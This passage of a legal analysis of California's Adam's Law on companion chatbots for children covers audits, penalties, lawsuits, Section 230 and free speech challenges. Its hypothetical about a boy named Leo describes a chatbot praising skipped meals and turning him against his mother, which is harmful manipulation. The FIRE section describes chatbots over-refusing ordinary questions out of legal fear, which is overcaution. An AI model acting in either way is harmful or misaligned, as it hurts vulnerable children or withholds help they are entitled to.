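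| Date | Company with $2 billion in revenue | Company with $200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Risk assessment and safety measures before launch; child safety policy online | The same |
| December 1, 2028 | First audit complete, a month before the deadline | No audit |
| Mid-January 2029 | Summary due to the Attorney General | Nothing |
| March 1, 2029 | Public summary due | Nothing |
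| March 2030 | New risk assessment and an extra audit before the update | New risk assessment only |
| December 2030 | Next regular audit due | Nothing |
| January 1, 2032 | Audits continue | Exemption ends and audits begin |

The small company can offer its chatbot to children for more than four years without an outside audit. It should have its first audit ready when the exemption ends, because the original 2029 deadline will have passed and the law provides no grace period after an exemption ends. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2029, it would lose the exemption on January 1, 2030.

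Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot is. A small company whose only product is a chatbot that acts as a best friend may put children at more risk than a large one selling a homework tool. The law also doesn't specify whether a parent company's revenue counts. If only the subsidiary's revenue counts, a large company could try to put its chatbot in a subsidiary that earns less than $500 million.

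### Are the audits worth having?

Industry groups opposed the audits throughout. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that there were too few qualified AI auditors and no clear standards for auditing something as complex as a chatbot's effect on children. It wrote that researchers who have spent their careers studying technology's effects haven't reached clear conclusions, so an auditing firm could hardly do better. TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that audits would be costly, would expose sensitive information and wouldn't necessarily make children safer than good internal testing would. It also pointed out that the legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier.

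The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This is the strongest complaint, and the wording of AB 1405 partly supports it, since auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

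Auditors don't need a theory of child development for much of a child safety audit. They can check whether sessions end after an hour, memory is off, linked parents receive notices and anyone reads the complaints. Adam's Law sets the standard for those checks. The lack of standards matters much more when auditors must judge whether the operator's measures against emotional reliance are adequate. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about that, and an operator could hire the more lenient one.

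The registry won't do much to prevent this. An auditor must submit its procedures and a description of its services, and the state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The state can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor, and it may adopt stricter professional standards. Until it adopts them, an operator won't be able to judge much about an auditor's quality from its registration.

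The shortage of auditors may be less serious than industry suggests. Senate appropriations staff cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide, and the revenue exemption should keep many of them out of the first round of audits. Accounting firms also want the work, and their state society told the Assembly committee that this kind of audit was already within its members' scope of practice. The firms know how to check controls, though most will need to hire people who understand children and language models.

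Fees could make the shortage worse. AB 1405 lets the agency that will run the registry charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 firms registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The figure of 50 is a guess, and the final version may cost less to run, but fees near that level would drive away small specialists.

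Supporters argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. The Los Angeles school district told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it valued outside oversight of whether the safeguards work as intended. At a hearing on AB 1405, the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. The comparison is useful but makes AI audits look better than they are, because AI auditors don't have rules as detailed as the accounting rules that financial auditors apply.

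In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking for more than California enacted. They asked companies to allow audits that regulators could review, and to let academics and civil society groups test chatbots before release and publish the results without the company's permission. Such outside testing would answer TechNet's point about internal testing better than an audit of documents can, because it would show how the chatbot behaves.

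Both sides could learn from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that companies had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and struggled with a small pool of auditors, and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. The Chamber is a lobby with an interest in the issue, and its letter doesn't name any companies or itemize the costs. Its claims are plausible, but they are evidence that the audits are expensive, not that they are ineffective. They also imply that the platforms did find auditors and complete the audits.

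California's two-year cycle should ease the problem of continuous audits, except for companies that often release riskier updates. The cost figures don't show whether the European audits have made children safer. The EU at least requires platforms to publish their audit reports, with redactions, so outsiders can compare what different auditors checked and found. In California, outsiders will have to compare summaries written by the companies.

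## Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors will be able to enforce all of Adam's Law, and families will be able to enforce some of it. Under Section 21816 of the chaptered text on GovBuddy, a prosecutor can win penalties without showing that any child was harmed, while a family must prove harm and can recover damages only for that harm.

### A prosecutor sues over broken time limits

Suppose an update in October 2027 switches off the one-hour and two-hour limits for 1,000 children, and the operator takes 30 days to restore them. The operator could face a lawsuit from any official who can already bring cases under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general law against unlawful and deceptive business practices. These officials are the Attorney General, district attorneys, and some city attorneys and county counsel, mainly in the largest cities.

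The maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a failure that affects 1,000 children counts as one violation, the operator faces up to $5 million if it was negligent and $15 million if it was intentional. But the law doesn't define how to count violations or when a child is "affected".

| How a court might count | Maximum if negligent | Maximum if intentional |
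|---|---|---|
| One violation, and only the 300 children who exceeded a limit | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| One violation for all 1,000 children | $5 million | $15 million |
| Two violations, one for each limit | $10 million | $30 million |
| One violation for each of the 30 days | $150 million | $450 million |

The figure of 300 is invented. An operator would argue that a child who never chats for an hour loses nothing when the limit fails. Daily counting seems unlikely, because the legislature removed a clause in earlier drafts that made each missed AI notice a "discrete violation". A prosecutor could reply that the clause covered only notices, so its removal has no bearing on time limits. A court can also award far less than the maximum, because the law sets no minimum.

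The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, wanted it to define "negligent" and "intentional". Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee thought the terms were familiar enough from injury law not to need definitions. An operator that released the update without testing the limits was probably negligent. If a manager noticed the failure in the first week and didn't fix it because children were chatting more, the violation became intentional. The law sets no penalty for a failure that was neither negligent nor intentional, so an operator that tested carefully but had an unforeseeable bug might owe nothing.

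Among public prosecutors, only the Attorney General can ask for an injunction, a court order that would make the operator fix the limits. A district attorney could win $5 million and the limits could still stay broken. A district attorney might be able to get an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because Adam's Law bars only private plaintiffs from using its violations in cases under that law. The operator would argue that the legislature had reserved injunctions for the Attorney General.

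Penalty money goes to the office that brought the case or, if the Attorney General sues, to a state fund for enforcing public rights. None of it goes to the children. Local prosecutors therefore have a financial reason to sue large operators, which may be useful if the Attorney General is busy.

### The two complaint channels

Prosecutors may first hear of a failure from a parent or teacher. From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must have a public channel for third parties to report incidents that concern a child's safety. By January 1, 2028, the Attorney General must open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots generally, including complaints from adults about their own use.

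The law gives the Attorney General no role in running the operators' complaint channels, although the legislators who wrote the bill described a single channel "overseen by the Attorney General" in their California State Senate press release. The law also doesn't require anyone to answer or investigate complaints, or to publish the totals. The June draft would have let people who used an operator's channel see other reports made through it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without that access, a parent whose son's time limit has failed can't find out whether other parents have reported the same problem.

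A complaint still has legal value because it shows what the operator knew. If those 40 parents reported the broken limits in the first week and the operator did nothing for three more weeks, a prosecutor would have a much better case for the $15,000 penalty. This is a reason for parents to write to the operator as well as the Attorney General, and to keep a copy.

### A family sues over a boy's eating disorder

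Leo is 14, and his chatbot's operator knows his age from his phone. In the spring of 2028, he wants to lose weight for wrestling. Over two months, the chatbot praises him for skipping meals and tells him his mother would only overreact. He collapses at practice and spends a week in the hospital.

His mother can sue on his behalf if his harm resulted from a violation of section 21812(d)(1) to (5). Those paragraphs cover:

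- the crisis response protocol;
- usage reminders, clear disclosures and other safeguards;
- the default settings and parental controls;
- the notice that the chatbot is an AI;
- reasonable measures against the 14 kinds of conduct, including encouraging disordered eating and discouraging a child from taking health concerns to an adult.

A family can't sue under Adam's Law over age checks, risk assessments, the child safety policy, audits, the limits on data, the usability of the controls, the operator's complaint channel or the duties that follow a death or serious self-harm. Advertising is a partial exception. A family can't sue under the section that contains the advertising rules, but it can sue over some violations of them, because the 14 kinds of conduct it can sue over include showing a child prohibited advertising during a chat.

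The exclusion of age checks could matter a great deal to a child whom the operator mistakes for an adult. The child's family would have to argue that the operator let a child use the chatbot without the required protections. The operator would reply that it had checked his age as the law requires and owed him only the adult version. The law doesn't settle who is right.

### How much harm is enough?

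The child must have suffered actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the statute doesn't define. California courts already use that phrase in negligence cases for distress that an ordinary, reasonable person couldn't cope with. Physical harm has no minimum, so Leo's hospital stay qualifies.

Assembly Judiciary Committee staff, writing about the version amended in April, gave three examples of actual harm: self-harm, a worsened mental health condition and a diagnosable psychological injury. A month of bad sleep and worse grades would probably not qualify, even if a chatbot clearly caused it.

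The financial threshold blocks almost all private lawsuits over small losses, even when many children are affected. Suppose a chatbot persuades 50,000 children to buy it a $20 gift each by saying it will be lonely otherwise. Together they lose $1 million, but no child loses more than $1,000, and the "per child" wording prevents them from combining their losses to reach the threshold. Only a prosecutor could act on that violation under Adam's Law.

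Parents can't avoid the threshold by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which normally lets people who have lost money sue over a business practice that violates another statute. Otherwise, a parent who paid for a subscription might have used that law to sue over a missing audit.

### What Leo's mother must prove

Leo's mother would need more evidence than the harmful replies, because the law only requires the operator to take reasonable measures. The operator's test results and any earlier complaints about dieting advice would help her most, but she would have to use the court process to get them.

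Leo's mother would also need his chats, and she should save them before she complains. The law requires operators to preserve records that indicate self-harm, but it lists disordered eating separately, so an operator could argue that Adam's Law did not require it to keep Leo's chats.

A child suing over a time limit that failed might not need to prove carelessness. The law requires operators to provide the limit, not just to take reasonable measures to provide it, and the words "negligent" and "intentional" appear only in the rules on penalties. On that reading, if a bug that wasn't the operator's fault harmed a child, the operator could owe the child damages even though a prosecutor could not collect a penalty.

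Leo's mother must then connect the violation to the harm. California's usual test is whether the defendant's failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a 2025 bill on AI liability. The failure doesn't have to be the only cause. The operator would point to Leo's coach, his teammates, the videos he watched and any earlier trouble with food as other causes. His mother would need to show that better safeguards would probably have made a difference, without the presumption that advocates wanted to copy from New York.

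Even if she wins, the operator may not pay for everything. Suppose a jury puts Leo's medical costs at $50,000 and his suffering at $150,000, and finds the operator 60% responsible and the coach 40%. Under the usual California rules, which the Assembly Judiciary Committee staff summarized, each defendant can be liable for all the economic losses, such as medical costs, but only for its own share of non-economic losses, such as suffering. The operator would owe up to $50,000 plus 60% of $150,000, or $140,000. It would probably also owe her reasonable attorney's fees, which could easily exceed $140,000 and may persuade a lawyer to take the case.

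Leo's mother can ask for an injunction too, although a district attorney suing under the same section cannot.

Section 21816 lets a parent sue "on behalf of" a child who suffers harm, but it does not mention a child's death or the parents' own loss, even though the law is named after a boy who died. Bereaved parents would probably have to rely on California's general rules for continuing a dead person's claim and on an ordinary wrongful death suit, like the one the Raines have brought.

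### The lost $1,000

SB 243 is more generous to people with smaller injuries. Section 22605 in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets an injured person recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law firm ZwillGen explains that this minimum lets people sue without proving a monetary loss. They must still have suffered some injury.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
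|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any person injured by a violation | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf; public prosecutors |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Harm required | Injury in fact | Actual harm, with thresholds for financial and emotional harm |
| Civil penalties | None, as Daily Journal notes | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child |

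The fixed sum of $1,000 applies to "a violation of this chapter", meaning the chapter SB 243 created. Adam's Law deletes that chapter's three duties to known minors and puts their replacements in a new chapter, which offers only actual damages. From January 1, 2027, a child who never receives an AI notice or a break reminder will therefore be unable to claim the $1,000. In their press release, the bill's authors promote the new right to sue but don't mention this loss.

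Children can still claim the fixed sum when an operator breaches the duties that SB 243 continues to impose for users of any age. If Leo had written about suicide and the operator had no protocol for referring him to a crisis service, his mother could sue under both laws. TechNet complained about this kind of overlap in its letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counting three ways to sue over one conversation and nothing to offset one award against another. Courts don't normally let anyone collect twice for the same loss, so the overlap is mainly an inconvenience.

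Claims from 2026 may also be at risk. California courts have sometimes ended pending cases when the legislature repealed the statute behind them without preserving existing claims, and Adam's Law has no clause that preserves claims under the three deleted duties. If a family sues over break reminders missed in 2026, the operator will probably argue that the repeal ended their claim.

The change shifts enforcement against small, widespread failures from families to prosecutors. If a missed notice had caused 100,000 children a small injury each, the operator could have owed them at least $100 million in damages under SB 243. Adam's Law allows higher penalties, but the children would receive none of the money, and the operator would pay only if a prosecutor decided to sue.

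### Ordinary injury claims and AB 316

Section 21817 preserves all duties and remedies under other law, so Leo's mother can add claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. None of these claims has the $1,000 threshold. They can also lead to punitive damages, which the legislature removed from Adam's Law itself, if the operator behaved badly enough. An operator that complies fully with Adam's Law can still lose an ordinary negligence case.

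Those claims may let families make some use of duties they can't enforce directly. California courts can treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so a missing risk assessment might help prove that an operator was careless. The operator would object that the legislature had deliberately left enforcement of the risk assessment requirement to prosecutors.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Leo's operator therefore could not argue that the chatbot acted autonomously when it praised fasting. But the law expressly lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. The operator could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen those replies, though a jury may see little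 difference between the two arguments.

AB 316 therefore changes less than its supporters hoped. According to the California Legislature's analysis, no court had tested the defense that AB 316 abolished, and AI companies had relied on other defenses. The bill preserves other defenses, so TechNet exaggerated when it warned that companies would become strictly liable for harm involving AI. OpenAI is using such defenses in a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

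### Section 230

An operator might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state law, so a successful defense would defeat a claim under Adam's Law as well as a negligence claim.

The Section 230 defense suits social media better than chatbots. Meta has asked a Los Angeles judge to throw out a verdict over a young woman's mental health, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In Leo's case, the operator's own system composed the messages praising Leo for skipping meals. The operator could argue that the system learned from text written by others and was responding to Leo's prompts, but a reply that no person had written before is hard to describe as someone else's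 information.

Some operators have a better argument that someone else provided the content. On a service where users create the characters, a character's cruelty may come from another user's instructions. A startup that rents its model could try to argue that the supplier provided the replies. Neither argument helps much against a claim about time limits, memory or missing notices, because those duties concern the operator's own design.

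A recent ruling makes the Section 230 defense less valuable in federal court, even where it might succeed. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it Section 230 protection. About 2,400 suits over social media addiction can therefore proceed, though the court did not decide whether Section 230 applies to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The judges treated Section 230 as a defense against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *Section 230*, criticize this distinction because the law's main benefit was getting weak cases dismissed early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that small services will also face long and costly cases.

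Under the ruling, if a family suing a chatbot operator in federal court defeats its Section 230 defense early, the case should move on to the exchange of evidence, including the operator's test results, instead of a year or more of appeals. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, where the Raines and many other families have sued. An operator that loses the Section 230 argument early in those courts can ask a higher court to review the decision right away, but the higher court can refuse.

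## The free speech objection

An operator that can't use Section 230 may still argue that parts of Adam's Law violate the First Amendment. That argument threatens the law more because a court that accepts it can strike down the rule, not just dismiss one family's claim. Legislators knew of the risk. At a hearing in July 2025, Padilla raised possible constitutional problems with his own bill, SB 243, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

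### FIRE's case against chatbot laws

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, has opposed many laws of this kind. It doesn't appear to have published a statement on Adam's Law, so its writing on other chatbot bills is the best guide to its likely objections.

FIRE accepts that a machine has no rights, but argues in *Same old playbook, new target* that chatbot laws restrict the rights of the people who develop and use chatbots. A user speaks by writing a prompt, and a developer makes expressive choices about how the chatbot answers. John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel for AI, gives examples of those choices in RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), an article about a bill in Congress. xAI loosely modeled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, while Anthropic gave Claude a written "constitution".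 Coleman argues that government rules on how chatbots respond would make them more alike.

FIRE objects most to rules about content. Its *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* criticizes bills that would forbid developers to train chatbots to give "emotional support", because the bills regulate the tone and content of replies. Adam's Law is narrower, since it allows a chatbot to comfort a child but not to encourage the child to rely on it for comfort. But that rule still depends on what the chatbot says, as do the rules on flattery, simulated romance and claims of sentience.

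FIRE also objects to age checks because they make adults give up their anonymity. Coleman asks whether someone in an abusive relationship would be as willing to ask a chatbot for advice if she had to identify herself first. FIRE regards required notices, including notices that users are talking to an AI, as compelled speech.

Coleman's most practical argument is that developers can't control every reply, so they will block much more than a law targets. If a 16-year-old asks how to cope with panic attacks, a good answer would probably be legal under Adam's Law. But an operator facing a penalty of up to $5,000 per child may make its chatbot refuse rather than risk a dispute over whether it was "attempting to treat" her. Such refusals would most hurt teenagers who have nobody else to ask.

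Vague wording adds to the free speech problem. American Innovators Network told legislators that the July draft's rule on sycophancy was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. The enacted rule on excessive praise is clearer, but operators must still guess how much praise is excessive, for example when a user shares a poem.

### The Assembly committee's reply

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the objection in their July analysis by arguing that a corporation's speech carries a message people have chosen, whereas a language model composes its replies piece by piece and nobody at the company picks the words. They quoted the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, who compares AI to a toaster, which also has no First Amendment rights. They suggested that the output of a traditional program might count as the programmer's speech because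 the program follows rules the programmer wrote, while a machine-learning system works out its own rules from data. The staff's position is that, until a court rules otherwise, the state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

This reply does little to answer FIRE, which already agrees that the machine has no rights. The dispute is about the rights of the people who build and use it, and the staff's sources are less helpful on that question. Sunstein also wrote that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. The staff quoted Eugene Volokh and two coauthors, who wrote that AI programs have "no self to express", but their article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, mainly because of users' rights.

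The staff's position would also allow restrictions that few supporters of Adam's Law would want. If chatbot replies had no free speech protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

Both sides have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. California's AB 316 bars companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, yet the committee's staff rely on that autonomy to deny that the output is anyone's speech. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for something it did not express, but operators' lawyers will point out the tension. An operator will also struggle to argue that a reply expressed its views if it has told another court that nobody could have predicted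 the reply.

The staff also wrote that the bill mostly covers "abhorrent" content that would make a human adult liable. That is a good defense of the rules on sexual material and encouraging self-harm, but not of the rule on praise, because an adult who praises a child excessively breaks no law.

### How strictly courts review speech laws

Much depends on which test a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Most laws fail.
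- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies when a law burdens speech only incidentally. The law must serve an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. Many laws pass.
- **A gentler test for disclosures** applies when a law makes a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product.
- **Rational basis review** applies to ordinary rules about products and conduct. The state needs only a sensible reason, and nearly every law passes.

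If chatbot output is not speech, rational basis review might apply even to the rules on what a chatbot may say. If it is speech, many of those rules will probably face strict scrutiny.

Protecting children does not by itself lower the standard Adam's Law must meet. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Calvert's *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (2026) describes that opinion as a bulwark for new communications technologies. The committee's analysis opens its free speech discussion with a line about technology that originally came from *Brown*.

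### What the courts have decided so far

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices even when an algorithm carries them out. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to a user's behavior.

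The committee's argument about autonomy comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a platform has made an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and remove them. She suggested that technology may weaken the connection to a human speaker, but she did not answer the question, and no other justice joined her opinion. Her example also involved removing other people's posts, not composing replies.

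*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is much closer on its facts. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. That ruling was narrower than the committee's analysis suggests when it describes her as rejecting the company's First Amendment defense. The case then settled without a final ruling on the question or a decision from an appeals court.

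*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. Because minors have no right to see that material, the Supreme Court treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether states may require age checks for material that minors have a right to see, which includes most of what a chatbot produces.

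That September, the Ninth Circuit ruled on SB 976, the social media law whose age standard Adam's Law borrows. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reported that the trade group NetChoice failed to block the law's age checks. The court found that challenge premature because the checks would not begin until 2027, so it did not rule on whether they were lawful. It also held that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on how the feed works, which makes it harder to challenge such a law in general terms.

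In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose again refused to block SB 976, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He reads it as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The ruling helps California, but it doesn't settle the free speech question for Adam's Law, because a chatbot operator is neither blocking nor recommending speech when its system writes a reply.

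Courts elsewhere have disagreed about social media laws for minors. *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote, however, that the law was probably unconstitutional. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors. Masnick sees that decision as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. None of these rulings involved a law on companion chatbots.

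### How the law's main provisions would fare

The ratings in this table are predictions. They assume that a court treats chatbot replies as speech, or at least as something users have a right to receive.

| Provision | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on obscene and sexual abuse material | None of the speech tests, since the First Amendment does not protect it | Low |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Gentler test for disclosures | Low |
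| Crisis referrals and notices to parents | Gentler test, or rational basis | Low |
| Memory and notifications off by default | Rational basis or intermediate | Low |
| Outside audits | Depends on the rule the auditor is checking | Low to moderate |
| Age checks | Intermediate, possibly strict | Moderate |
| Risk assessments and the duty to reduce risks | Possibly strict | Moderate |
| Time limits | Intermediate or strict | Moderate to high |
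| Rules on praise, emotional reliance, special understanding and sentience | Strict | High |

FIRE's concern about age checks and anonymity, like the privacy objection, is much stronger for people using a website without an account than for people using an app. California can't defend the checks by arguing, as Texas did, that children have no right to the material. It could better argue that the law shuts nobody out and only determines which version of the chatbot each user gets.

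An operator can also avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's version, but adults would then get a chatbot limited to what California considers suitable for children. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that reduced adults to reading only what was fit for children. California would answer that the operator, not the state, chose this option. That answer may not persuade adults who want to use the full product anonymously.

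**Time limits.** In the ruling closest to these limits, a federal court in Virginia temporarily blocked a law that set daily time limits for minors on social media on February 27, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Parents could change those limits, as they can under Adam's Law. However, the court in San Jose left in place SB 976's default limit of one hour a day. That limit covers only personalized feeds, so a teenager who reaches it can still search for information or write to friends. The limit in Adam's Law stops all chatting, even if a 17-year-old is asking about an election.

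California can argue that the time limits apply whatever the subject, so they need only survive intermediate scrutiny. It will also stress that parents can lift them. *Brown* weakens the argument about parents. California claimed in that case that it was helping parents, and Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the law imposed the government's authority "subject only to a parental veto". Under SB 1119, children without a linked parent have no one who can lift the limits.

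**What a chatbot may say.** Some of these rules are quite safe from a free speech challenge. The rule on obscene matter defines it narrowly enough to cover only speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. California has an obvious and urgent reason to stop chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves. The ban on claiming to be human is a rule against deception, and the ban on soliciting gifts resembles ordinary consumer protection.

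Romance is a harder case. Protecting a 13-year-old from a chatbot that courts her is a strong reason for a rule, but Adam's Law has no exception for fiction. A 15-year-old learning the part of Juliet might ask a chatbot to read Romeo's lines. The sensible view is that Romeo is courting Juliet rather than the student, but an operator worried about breaking the law could have the chatbot refuse.

An operator could also argue that the rule on sentience takes a side in a philosophical dispute, because it covers a chatbot that claims to be conscious but not one that denies it. Courts are especially hostile to laws that favor one viewpoint. California would answer that a company should not tell children something about its product that it can't support. That argument seems right for a sales pitch but weaker for a conversation about philosophy.

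The rule on praise looks the most vulnerable to this objection. The harm from one extravagant compliment is small, and California would have to explain why a narrower rule, such as a ban on flattery designed to keep a child chatting, would not be enough. The requirement to take only "reasonable measures" helps the state's case somewhat, because it regulates an operator's precautions and doesn't punish every bad reply. But the precautions are still meant to stop particular messages.

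Specific rules are at least easier to defend against this objection than a general one. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked Arkansas Act 901, which made platforms liable for designs with certain harmful effects on users. NetChoice had argued that the act violated the First Amendment and was too vague, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reported that the judge found the act covered too much protected speech. The August 17 draft of SB 1119 had a similar problem because it included a general duty to prevent unreasonable risks. The legislature deleted that duty, which weakened the law but made it less vulnerable to a challenge.

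FIRE's objection to compelled speech is least convincing when applied to the AI notice, because "You are talking to an AI" is true, short and hard to dispute. Colorado's requirement that social media companies inform minors about the health effects of using their platforms was more contentious. A federal judge blocked it in November 2025, finding that it probably failed strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). In a similar suit over AB 56, California's law on social media warning labels, NetChoice argues that the state can't force a service to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

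Risk assessments are more vulnerable than they look, because California has already lost a case over a similar requirement. Its 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code made companies report on whether their online services could expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies judge speech on the state's behalf.

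Adam's Law differs in two ways that may let it survive a challenge. Operators can keep their risk assessments private, and the assessments cover how the operator's own product behaves, not what other people post. Testing whether a chatbot tells children to stop eating looks much like safety testing any other product. But an operator must also reduce every risk of severe psychological harm that it identifies, which could mean changing what the chatbot says about religion, war or sex. The 2024 ruling would help a challenger most against this requirement.

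Audits are safer from a free speech challenge when they check facts, such as whether sessions end after an hour. But if a court struck down the rule on flattery, California could hardly still require auditors to check for flattery.

### What would survive if a court struck down part of the law

Section 4 of the chaptered text on GovBuddy makes the act severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stays in force as far as it can work without it. Losing the rule on praise would do little damage, because the other 13 rules on what a chatbot may do, the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on advertising don't depend on it.

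Losing section 21811, the age section, would be far worse. Most of the law's duties apply only to an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined pursuant to Section 21811". If a court struck down that section, operators could argue that nobody had determined any ages under it, so those duties applied to no one. A court that wanted to save the law could apply them to any operator that knew it had child users. That would be close to what the legislature wanted, but it would reward companies for not finding out whether their users were children, as SB 243 did.

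Severability could also leave children with less protection than they had in 2026. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors in one section of the act and creates their replacements in another. If a court blocked a replacement, the old duty would not automatically return. California would have to persuade the court that the legislature would never have deleted the old duty without a new one. That is probably true, but the state could have avoided having to argue it by writing a fallback into the act.

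A challenger will probably attack individual rules rather than the whole law. Under *Moody*, anyone who challenges an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That would be difficult here because the law covers hotlines and push notifications as well as flattery.

### Who might sue

Nobody appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court as of early December 2026. In early November, however, Meta, Google and TikTok filed three suits over AB 1709, the law on addictive features that Newsom signed on the same day. Meta argues in its complaint that AB 1709 makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", according to *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026). That description would fit Adam's Law's rules on chatbot replies better than it fits a rule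 on infinite scroll.

AI companies also sue over such laws. In July 2026, xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Masnick does not admire xAI, but he thought it had a good case because the ban was badly drafted.

Several things may explain why no one has sued over Adam's Law. OpenAI endorsed it, and companies that exclude children will have few duties beyond the age check. Most of the duties don't begin until July 2027, so a court might call an early challenge premature, as the Ninth Circuit did with SB 976. The age section is the most likely first target because it takes effect on January 1.

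Instead of suing first, an operator can wait until a prosecutor or a family sues and then raise the First Amendment as a defense, even if it endorsed the law. That argument has already come up in the Florida State University shooting case. In October 2026, a victim's widow told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling there wouldn't bind any court in California, but it could address the question that the settlement in *Garcia* left open.

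## The objection that the evidence is weak

If a court reviews Adam's Law strictly, California will have to show that its rules address a real harm. Some critics say the legislature acted before it had the evidence.

### The Reason Foundation's critique

Shekhovtsova (2026) makes this case in *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety*, written for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The article, which covers the 2026 laws on social media and companion chatbots together, argues that California dictated how companies design online services before it had enough information to tell whether the lighter rules of earlier years worked. Shekhovtsova also worries about the precedent, because other states often copy California.

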